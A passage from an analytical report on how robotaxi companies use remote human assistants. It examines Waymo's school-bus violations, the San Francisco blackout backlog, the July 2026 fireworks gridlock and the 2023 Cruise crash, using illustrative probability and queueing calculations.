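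A car in Atlanta behaved similarly on 22 September. It stopped and then steered round the front of a school bus, close to children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, and no collisions.

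The Austin school district was keeping its own count of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November, mentions 19 documented incidents and the district's request that Waymo stop running during pick-up and drop-off hours. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

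The November correction could have worked as intended and still not prevented what happened on 12 January. It stopped the software from prioritising clearing the road over waiting for the bus. On the facts published so far, the January car waited, and moved only after a remote assistant told it there was nothing to wait for. The recall report does not mention remote assistance.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after the correction was in place. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), although schools were on holiday for part of that time. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents. If assistants' answers caused some of them,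 changing how the car recognises a bus will only partly help. Nobody has published how many of the 24 Austin cases involved a remote assistant, and the NTSB describes an exchange with an assistant in only one of them.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as at least four did on East Oltorf Street before the Waymo moved. Waymo says it is confident that its cars do better than people around school buses, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars do perhaps ten times worse, but he does not show his calculation. To settle this, someone would have to publish how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter.

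### Do vehicles ignore dangerous advice?

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. His office's report on their replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, finds that every company said its driving system would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

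The companies have a reasonable case, especially when the danger is an object the vehicle can detect. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes driverless trucks that act on a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so. According to Motional's letter, its car stops and sends the agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. If the car then detects an object in the planned path, it will not proceed, whatever the agent suggested. May Mobility's system can also delay or adjust a suggestion. If an assistant tells a taxi to pass a parked lorry and a cyclist appears in the gap, a check of this kind should stop the taxi, because its sensors can detect the cyclist even if the assistant doesn't notice.

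On East Oltorf Street there may have been nothing to detect, since other cars were using the lanes freely. A driver has to stop for a school bus even before any child is visible, because a child might step out from in front of it. A system can reject wrong advice only if it has a separate source of information about the situation. The car's only basis for rejecting the "No" was its own reading of the lights and stop arms, which it had just sent to a person to check.

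Waymo also notes in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses, so a car might well have braked for a child. That lowers the harm from following bad advice, but the car still follows the advice, and braking may not prevent a collision when a child appears at close range. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

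One incident can't show how often the checks fail. The companies could help by publishing how much advice their systems reject. Markey asked for a similar figure, the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. Aurora replied only that the frequency of assistance varies, and May Mobility treated the figure as confidential.

### How much a "No" should count

A car that is unsure of its reading of the bus's signals still has some evidence about them before it asks the remote assistant, and a sensible system would combine that evidence with the assistant's answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the combined probability. The numbers here are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

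Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the signals are active, and that assistants answer this question correctly 98 per cent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. Now take 1,000 such encounters. The signals are active in 900 of them, and the assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18. The signals are off in the other 100, and the assistants rightly answer "No" in 98. That makes 116 answers of "No", of which 18 are wrong:

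P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

When a remote assistant who is right 98 per cent of the time answers "No", there is still about a 16 per cent chance that children are getting on or off the bus. That figure depends heavily on the probability the car had assigned to this before the answer.

| Car's confidence that the signals are active, before asking | Chance they are active after a "No" (assistant right 98% of the time) | Chance they are active after a "No" (assistant right 90% of the time) |
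|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 16% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% |

McNamara's remark about confident cars applies to the bottom row, where the car's software rated the signals as almost certainly on but still sent the question to a remote assistant. If the car drives off after a "No", the signals are still more likely to be on than off.

To apply the decision rule, suppose that passing a bus with active signals does 1,000 units of harm on average and that the bus will leave within a minute. In 1,000 encounters, a car that is 90 per cent sure the signals are active and never asks would wait every time. A car that asks and obeys would drive off 116 times, 18 of them illegally. At the earlier quiet-street rate of 2 units for each minute of standing still, asking would avoid 232 units of harm from waiting but add 18,000 from illegal passes. It would be worthwhile only if assistants were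 wrong less than about once in 4,500 answers. At the fast-lane rate of 50 a minute, asking would avoid 5,800 units, still much less than 18,000. If passing a bus did only a tenth of the assumed harm, asking would still do more harm than waiting on the quiet street but less in the fast lane.

Now suppose the car estimates only a 10 per cent chance that the signals are active, and would drive on without help. In 1,000 such encounters, it would pass 100 buses with active signals. If it requested remote assistance first, it would pass two, so the same assistant, with the same error rate, would prevent 98 illegal passes.

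A remote answer to a question like this one lowers risk if the car would otherwise have gone ahead, but can raise it if the car would otherwise have waited. The Austin car had stopped, but it is not public whether it would have stayed there without an answer, or what its confidence was.

The calculation also overstates how much the assistant helps, because it ignores the chance that whatever led the car to request help, such as glare, also misleads the person. The 98 per cent figure is a guess. The letters from Aurora, May Mobility and Motional describe how the companies monitor their staff but give no error rates. Laboratory experiments on visual search have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which would be a concern if most queries about buses turned out to be harmless. But those results may not apply here, because searching an image for a hidden object differs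 from answering a car's query about a bus.

### Safeguards against a wrong answer

The simplest protection is for the car to keep waiting when the assistant's answer contradicts what the car has detected. At a school bus this causes little delay, because the wait normally ends when the driver folds the stop arms away. It can't be an absolute rule, because then there would be no point in asking, and a car that mistook an empty parked bus for a loading one might wait a long time. A better rule would weigh the answer against the car's earlier confidence, as in the table, and let the car move only when the remaining chance that the signals are active is low enough. If the car still can't move after a minute or so, the case should go to somebody else. Waymo has a team in the United States for more complex work such as dealing with emergency services, and Motional keeps supervisors on site.

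A second assistant could also check every answer that would set a stationary car moving. In the 1,000 encounters above, this would mean 116 extra checks, because the other 884 answers are "Yes" and leave the car where it is. If the second person's mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance that the signals are active after two answers of "No" drops from 16 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

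The two assistants' mistakes probably won't be independent, because both see the same misleading picture. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. Companies could reduce the overlap by hiding the first answer from the second assistant and showing that person a different camera view or an earlier stretch of video.

Replaying the video is useful for a single assistant too. An assistant who joins the live view partway through might see a bus at the roadside and cars going past, while the previous ten seconds might show the stop arms swinging out and the lights flashing. Waymo's assistants can already rewind, but the system could play the clip automatically before it accepts an answer that lets the car go. This would add a few seconds of delay, which matters little while a car is properly stopped for a bus but more in a live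 freeway lane. A replay won't help if the cameras never had a clear view of the signals.

The wording of the question deserves as much attention. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the assistant can't see any signals, and the car proceeds in all three cases. It would be safer to ask about the lights and the stop arms separately, and to let the car move only if the assistant reports seeing the lights off and the arms folded. Reversing the question so that "Yes" means "go" would create a different risk, because assistants may click "Yes" out of habit. Motional's practice of asking an agent to approve a plan may carry a similar risk.

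An "unsure" button would deal with the third meaning. In the invented example, suppose assistants would press it in 12 of the 18 cases where they would otherwise wrongly answer "No", and in 20 of the 98 where "No" was right. The car would then drive past six active buses instead of 18, and wait unnecessarily at 20 others. That looks like a good trade at a school bus. But the button doesn't help when an assistant is confident and wrong, and assistants may avoid it if their employer rewards speed. Motional's performance measures include the time an agent takes to resolve a request, and pressing "unsure" would leave the request unresolved.

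Having the car wait when its own assessment conflicts with the assistant's answer seems the best of these measures to start with. It needs no extra staff unless the car stays stuck, and it works even when the assistant is careless. But it relies on the car's own confidence, which the freeway incidents give little reason to trust. A second reviewer and a clearer question would still help when that confidence is wrong.

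### Finding the wrong answers

Companies also try to learn from mistakes. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that could have gone better, builds a simulation of each for training, and counsels the person responsible. It dismisses staff who keep making errors or make a severe enough one.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the error. When a car follows a wrong "No" and nothing happens, the record can look much like that of a right answer. A company that counts only crashes and complaints will underestimate q. To measure it properly, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the answers that permitted movement, including those that caused no trouble, against the full video.

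School buses in Austin, where the error occurred, carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Koopman thinks these cameras are the main reason so many of the reports come from Austin. In Atlanta, he notes, reports depend on someone seeing a robotaxi pass a bus illegally.

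## Too many requests at once: the San Francisco power outage, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars requested help at once that the answers came late. Three weeks later, a single car in Austin got a wrong answer to its request, but nobody has reported wrong answers in San Francisco. The problem there was the length of the wait, T in the decision rule, which is normally a matter of seconds.

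A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can cross, and it stays stopped until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, explained that the company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

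### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, contain enough detail to reconstruct the day. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city responded on 13 February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency prepared with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers who run the 911 line.

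| Time | Waymo | SFMTA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | Cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and spend time moving it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers begin phoning Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down | |
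| 5:14–5:28 pm | | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo, and staff phone the hotline |
| 5:32–5:53 pm | | Crews go to a fire off Grant Avenue. A Waymo blocks one of them, and a dispatcher waits on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalling cars | Staff phone again to ask when a Waymo field team will reach the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | | Reports of incidents reach their peak |

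The car at the substation may have stopped for the fire engines rather than a signal, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Waymo's account of a quiet early afternoon. Neither filing explains why requests surged at about five even though some signals had been out since noon. The sun set just before five that day. Darkness and evening traffic may have made junctions harder to judge, but that is a guess.

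Suspending the service did not end the problem quickly. Some of the people who contacted the city between six and eight were probably reporting cars that had already been stopped for a while. But a suspension only prevents new trips. Empty cars still have to cross junctions without working traffic lights on their way to a depot, and they can request confirmation at each one.

Late answers matter most when a waiting car is in front of an emergency vehicle. The ambulance reached its destination near Natoma and 7th Streets 40 minutes late. At 5:32, as the city dispatched the crews to Grant Avenue, it told automated-vehicle companies to avoid the area. Eleven minutes later, dispatchers were phoning Waymo about a car that completely blocked the street.

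### What the figures count

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area without power. Waymo counted 1,593 stoppage events there, which California's reporting rules define as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of them, and staff had to retrieve the rest. After a public hearing in March, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary also gives the number of stops, over 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis, but the 829 vehicles averaged nearly two stops each.

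Waymo cautioned that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops, because erratic drivers, congestion or a stationary vehicle ahead held up some of the cars. The company also argued that without an expert reviewing each case, nobody can be certain that a car needed the help it got. These are fair points, but it matters more that the total doesn't reflect how long the stops lasted, so a two-minute wait counts the same as a two-hour one.

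Waymo has also said that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four successful crossings for each one, so they were fairly good at crossing dark signals. The failure came from a minority of crossings, and from a rule that kept a car stopped until its request was answered, however long that took.

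SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them mentioned more than one vehicle, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven incidents a Waymo blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, 911 operators were handling about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

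The city says its records are incomplete because its staff were responding to an emergency, not evaluating robotaxis. City staff documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved immobilised vehicles, whereas Waymo knew of two. It is also hard to separate the harm caused by stopped cars from the harm the outage would have caused anyway. There were 1,593 stops and 42 reported incidents, so most stops led to no report, possibly because many were short or because people were too busy to call. The detailed reports that Waymo files with the commission would help to settle this, but the company claims they are confidential and the city cannot see them.

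### Ten assistants and a surge

An invented example shows how a remote assistance centre that works well on ordinary days can fail within minutes. Ten assistants each clear two requests a minute, so together they can clear 20. Requests arrive at random, at an average of 12 a minute. The standard formula for the chance that a request finds everybody busy is called Erlang C. With c assistants, λ requests a minute and μ answers a minute from each assistant, the load is a = λ/μ, and

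P(wait) = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + A), where A = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a).

The average wait over all requests is P(wait)/(cμ − λ). Here the load is six, so six of the ten assistants are busy on average. About 10 per cent of requests have to wait, and the average wait over all requests is 0.8 seconds.

| Requests a minute | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 0.8 seconds |
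| 16 | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 24 | Soon all of them | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

The formula doesn't apply at 24 requests a minute because demand exceeds the assistants' capacity, though only by a fifth. The backlog grows by four vehicles a minute, so after half an hour 120 are waiting, and the last of them will wait six minutes. If requests then return to 12 a minute, the assistants need another 15 minutes to clear the queue. By then, about 600 vehicles will have waited two minutes or more, long enough to count as stoppage events in California.

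A manager tracking the average annual wait would hardly notice one such evening. At 12 requests a minute, the centre handles about 6.3 million a year, so the evening would add less than 0.03 seconds to the average.

### Why requests with a common cause are different

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent. This is reasonable for parked lorries, because a lorry in one district doesn't make a car in another district more likely to ask for help. Random peaks and lulls then largely cancel out, especially in a larger fleet. If the fleet in the example doubled and sent 24 requests a minute, 17 assistants would be enough to keep the average wait at 0.8 seconds. A company can therefore double its fleet without doubling its staff, which is one reason the business is attractive.

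A blackout removes that saving, since twice as many cars on dark streets send about twice as many requests in the same few minutes. Suppose the original 12 requests a minute came in batches, with 100 cars sending requests together every eight minutes and 20 seconds. The same ten assistants would take five minutes to clear each batch, then have nothing to do for more than three minutes. The average wait would rise from 0.8 seconds to two and a quarter minutes, even though the average demand had not changed.

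Delays can also create new requests. Soon after the outage, Smith suspected in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo lacked a good system for assessing, ranking and reassigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, and that a poor system could make delays compound. He was speculating, and he also offered other explanations, such as lost wireless contact or cars that rejected whatever the assistants advised. Waymo's later account of a backlog best fits his suspicion about capacity, but it doesn't show how well the company managed the queue.

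In the invented example, such a spiral could start if a quarter of the answers arrived too late to be useful and the cars sent their requests again. With 24 new requests and five repeats a minute, the backlog would grow by nine a minute and reach 270 after half an hour. After new requests dropped back to 12 a minute, it would still take 90 minutes to clear. If two-fifths of the answers were too late, the backlog would not shrink even after the surge ended.

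Cars waiting for remote help may also be blocking each other. Smith noticed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis in the pictures from December. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that if the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights", according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). If an assistant answers the third car in such a line before the first, the third car still can't move and may have to send another request. Software that treats each request separately can't avoid this, because it has no information about which car is in front.

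### Seventy assistants for 3,000 vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles. That figure includes the team that deals with emergency services and collisions, so fewer than 70 were available for ordinary questions. Waymo hasn't published how many were working on 20 December 2025.

Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. If each assistant answered two requests a minute, a rate made up for illustration, together they would clear 140 a minute. If all 829 vehicles had been on dark streets at once, and no other city needed help, each could have made a request about once every six minutes. A car crossing San Francisco may well reach several traffic lights in that time. However, the 829 vehicles were spread over 11 hours, and most crossings may have needed no confirmation.

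Outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones. All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. SFCTA reports that at the March hearing, Waymo's representatives wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when the company would add capacity. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published the two numbers needed to calculate a rough ratio. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). With the same 70 assistants, that would be 57 vehicles each instead of 43.

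### Research on how many people to hire

Years before the outage, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) mathematically studied a remote support centre where requests arrive in large batches. Each batch comes from a single car. As the car approaches something difficult, computers simulate many ways the next moments could unfold, and each person in a pool advises on one of them. The car then uses the advice that fits what actually happens.

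The model treats work like water in a reservoir. The level jumps when a batch of requests arrives and falls as people finish their tasks. A manager chooses an acceptable risk of exceeding the centre's capacity, say one in a thousand, and the method gives the number of staff needed to stay below that risk. In this analysis, the number of staff grows in proportion to the size of the batches, so larger batches do not bring the staffing savings that a large fleet gets when requests are independent.

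Daw and colleagues conclude that remote centres are substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. This is probably right for everyday requests, but it depends on realistic figures for the size and timing of batches. Their method allows for request times that are correlated or vary during the day, and they list disasters among the other situations that produce large batches. A robotaxi company could therefore adapt the method to blackouts, but the answer would be sensitive to the number of cars affected, which the company would have to estimate from very few examples.

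Demand for remote operators can be far higher in an emergency than in ordinary driving. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses an earlier estimate, based on queueing theory, that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. In the paper's emergency scenario, 147,000 vehicles need remote drivers at the same time, almost eight per operator. The shortage is worse when vehicles need remote driving rather than answers to quick questions, because an operator has to finish driving one vehicle before helping another.

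Freight research shows that the number of remote drivers a company needs depends on the queue limit it sets. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) compares 250 truck drivers with 125 remote drivers, who can switch to other vehicles between trips. A company can use the results to find the smallest staff that keeps either the average or the longest queue within a chosen limit. For robotaxis in a city, limiting the longest queue is better, because the average can be low even when a long queue at one point keeps an ambulance waiting.

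### Ranking the requests

If some vehicles have to wait, software could put the urgent ones first. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, propose a system in which each car sends a compact description of its surroundings and its planned path to a central computer. A language model on that computer describes the scene to the operator and rates how urgently the operator needs to step in, from 0 to 10. A rating of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger.

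The descriptions are about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for raw camera images, which helps when many cars share a busy network. In tests on 1,982 recorded or altered driving plans, 12.12 per cent of the system's urgency ratings were unacceptable, meaning they were either below a human-checked label or more than two points above it. The rate was 15.14 per cent for a general-purpose model given the same information as text. Each rating took 4.4 seconds on average, so one processor rating 829 cars one at a time would need about an hour, although the design allows it to handle many cars together.

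Peng and colleagues tested the system only on stored data, without operators or a live fleet. The scale also doesn't suit a blackout very well, because it measures whether a car's plan is dangerous. A car waiting at a dark signal is safe but inefficient, so it and the hundreds of others doing the same should all score about five. To rank the cars that evening, an operator would have needed to know which one was blocking an ambulance or had ten others stuck behind it. That requires the position of every car in the fleet and a feed from the emergency services.

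Ranking requests also doesn't shorten the queue unless it frees cars that would otherwise have requested help again. In the example, 120 vehicles would still be waiting after half an hour, but the highest-priority ones could be at the front. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a system for triaging operational problems, but doesn't describe how the system ranks them.

### Fewer questions

The most promising remedy is to reduce the number of requests the cars send. Waymo told the commission in January that it could now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. In effect, staff answer once for a whole district. In the example, cutting requests from 24 to 18 a minute would bring the average wait back to about 20 seconds.

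A wrong answer now applies to every car in the district. Some signals inside a blackout area may still work, and police officers may be directing traffic at others, as they were in San Francisco that evening. The May 2026 collision that led to one of Waymo's November recalls happened after a car lost sight of an officer who had signalled it to stop. A car that asks less often at dark junctions has to recognise such officers by itself. Waymo could limit the risk by having cars skip the confirmation only when they detect a dark signal with nobody directing traffic.

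A more general fix would be to tell each car how long the queue is. Under the decision rule, a car should ask for help when its chance of being wrong, p, is greater than q + cT/H. Take q as 0.005 and H as 1,000 again, and suppose that standing at a busy junction does 10 units of harm a minute. The threshold for asking is then 1 per cent with a half-minute wait and 6.5 per cent with a six-minute wait. As the queue grew, cars with p below the higher threshold would cross without asking, and the rest would get an answer sooner. This works for any cause of a surge, including an unforeseen one. But it relies on the cars' estimates of p, and a car that underestimates p would become more dangerous just when the streets were most disorderly.

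### Alerts and suspensions

Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, the suspension came about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the invented example, a manager who acted after five minutes would face a backlog of 20 cars, compared with 220 after 55 minutes.

An alert saves time only if someone has already decided how to respond to it. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems, and he called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems right, although the cars apparently coped for the first few hours. Waymo could have stopped accepting trips into the area without power at three o'clock, when it was already recalling cars because of power failures at its own facilities. It would have lost some fares, and some passengers would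 have had to find another way home during the blackout.

### Reserve staff and smaller fleets

Waymo's assistants work from a general pool and take the next request from any vehicle, according to the company's letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). This suits a local emergency, because assistants who would otherwise be helping cars in Phoenix can help those in San Francisco. It helps much less with a fault that affects every city, such as a bad software release.

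Reserve assistants need to start early, before a long queue builds up. In the example, 17 assistants could answer 24 requests a minute as quickly as ten could answer 12. If the extra seven logged on after half an hour, 120 cars would already be waiting, and all 17 assistants would need another 12 minutes to clear the queue. Waymo says that more than 100 specialists and a team of incident managers are available around the clock for its worst incidents, but it describes their job as planning and coordinating the response, not answering requests from cars. Training some of them to answer requests would be a cheap way to create a reserve.

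Regulators could limit fleet size by requiring that a company be able to answer every car in a district within, say, five minutes if they all asked at once. Ten assistants working at the hypothetical speed could clear 100 requests in that time, so the limit would be 100 cars. For 829 cars, the company would need 83 assistants, more than it had on duty worldwide in February. The requirement is severe because not every car will ask, but it lets a company choose whether to hire more people, make its cars ask less, or keep fewer cars in one place.

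SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. These requirements would be more flexible than a fixed cap, which SFMTA didn't request, but a plan can look convincing and still fail in an emergency. An exercise in which a company sends its centre several hundred simulated requests would provide better evidence and cost very little.

### A line for emergency services

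Waymo already had a separate telephone hotline for emergency services in December. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on that hotline. The company has since given hotline dispatchers more training.

The hotline had also failed six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its Emergency Operations Center, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor. More training won't help if too few people answer the phone or if they can't get the car moved. In the ambulance case, staff were still asking, 27 minutes after their first call, when a field team would arrive.

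A useful line for emergency services would have its own staff, whom the company couldn't reassign to ordinary requests during a surge. They would be able to move an emergency request to the front of the queue, see which cars were blocking the one in question, and release that car at once to a firefighter standing next to it. Releasing a car to a firefighter is partly a matter of law, and both California and the federal government have been working on new duties towards emergency services. But San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that firefighters should not routinely move robotaxis, so it can only be a last resort.

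### The fireworks of July 2026

The next large test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The Star reports that Waymo prepared this time by sending an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center, restricting where passengers could hail its cars and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Even so, reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the show. Several had run out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic.

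Removing some of the vehicles took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show. A resident quoted in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) described a line of cars that stopped behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Human drivers took a while to realise that the whole line was stationary, and overtook the cars one by one.

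Waymo was one of several causes of the gridlock. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) describes larger crowds than expected, with many people driving their own cars. At nine o'clock, two-thirds of Uber's drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 miles an hour or less. Uber blamed Waymo for blocking a few key roads, but Uber competes with Waymo. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

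The improvements made since December did little to help that night. Marking a blackout region doesn't help when the signals work and the road is full of people. The alerts Waymo described in January are triggered by requests about dark signals, so a surge of requests about crowds might not have set them off. The restriction on hailing may have kept some cars away, but it didn't prevent the stalls. An employee in the operations centre was probably quicker to reach than a hotline, but couldn't get a tow truck through a traffic jam.

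Remote assistants may have been overloaded again. Koopman pointed out in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at the same time. Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service, and a car without a connection can't get remote help. However, Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long they waited, and it attributes the disruption to extreme congestion. The cars with flat batteries were held up by a shortage of tow trucks, not assistants. Waymo could have reduced that shortage by sending cars with a low charge home before the roads filled up and by parking its recovery vehicles in the area beforehand.

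The company replies that it has handled other big events successfully, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those events are evidence that its fleet can keep running when there are crowds, but they don't test its measures for blackouts. Testing those would take another large power failure or a realistic exercise.

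## When stopping or pulling over does the harm: Cruise in 2023 and Baidu in 2026

The robotaxis that waited for help during San Francisco's power outage did most of their harm by being in the way. The decision rule counts that harm for each minute a vehicle stands still, but assumes that the vehicle reached its stopping place safely and can stay there, neither of which is certain. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then moved again to get out of traffic, dragging her along the road. In Wuhan in March 2026, about 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in traffic and stayed there, some with passengers who could not safely get out.

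### The Cruise collision

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. After the collision, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report with a partly redacted annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) built a single timeline from the two documents. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible, because the company was trying to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

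At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan hit her at nearly 22 miles an hour. Its human driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car with nobody in it was approaching at about 18 miles an hour. She landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the time she landed, and that a human driver probably couldn't have braked in time. The car began to brake half a second after she landed.

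| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Cruise car | Remote staff in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact | |
| 0.23 s | Runs over her with the left front wheel | |
| 1.78 s | Stops | |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over, dragging her | |
| 3.8 s | Left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement | |
| Within 5 s | | Connect to slightly delayed video and sound |
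| 5.8 s | Detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop | |
| 8.8 s | Stops for good, about 20 feet further on | |
| 3 min | Sends a 14-second video that ends before the pull-over | |
| 8 min | | Hear from emergency crews, who ask them to keep the car still |

The software's response to a collision depended on where the impact was. An impact at the front called for an emergency stop, and one at the side called for the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane. The software determined the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. But the woman was so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors it relied on, which measure distance with laser light, detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software located her beside the car instead of in front of it.

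Even the milder response should have left the car where it was, because the car was already in the outermost lane. But the digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over.

Exponent rules out failure to recognise a person as a cause of the car's second movement. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, even if it hadn't identified what it was. The software therefore classed this collision as one with a vulnerable person, but its design still allowed the car to set off again because the impact seemed to be at the side.

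The car stopped the second time because its left rear wheel turned differently from the others, which triggered a check for mechanical trouble. It did not stop because it had found the pedestrian. Her lower legs were visible to the wide-angle left camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Without the mechanical check, the car could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

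### Would waiting for a person have prevented the second movement?

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for any remote assistant to connect. According to Koopman's reconstruction, the staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A Cruise employee who interviewed them the following week noted that one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and that another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel didn't manage to interview either of them, so this evidence is second-hand.

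A remote assistant with a stop button would have made little difference, because the dangerous movement took only seven seconds. Someone who connected at five seconds and needed two more to react would have stopped the car perhaps a second or two before it stopped by itself.

A rule that the car must stay put until a person released it would have prevented the movement at 1.83 seconds and the dragging that followed, unless that person wrongly released it. Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning record a plan to tell NHTSA that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision", for which the designed response was a pull-over. That description can't explain the second movement, which began before anyone had connected, but it suggests that a remote assistant in Arizona might have approved a pull-over if the car had sent a request to clear the lane.

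A better question would have been where the pedestrian was. The staff had the sound of the impact and a camera view that showed her legs, neither of which the car was using well. In that respect they were better placed than the assistant in Austin, who had to judge a bus's signals from the same pictures as the car. If an assistant had been required to locate her before releasing the car, they would have had a good chance of finding her, and failing to find her would have been a reason not to release it. Koopman recommends much the same condition, that the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before it moves.

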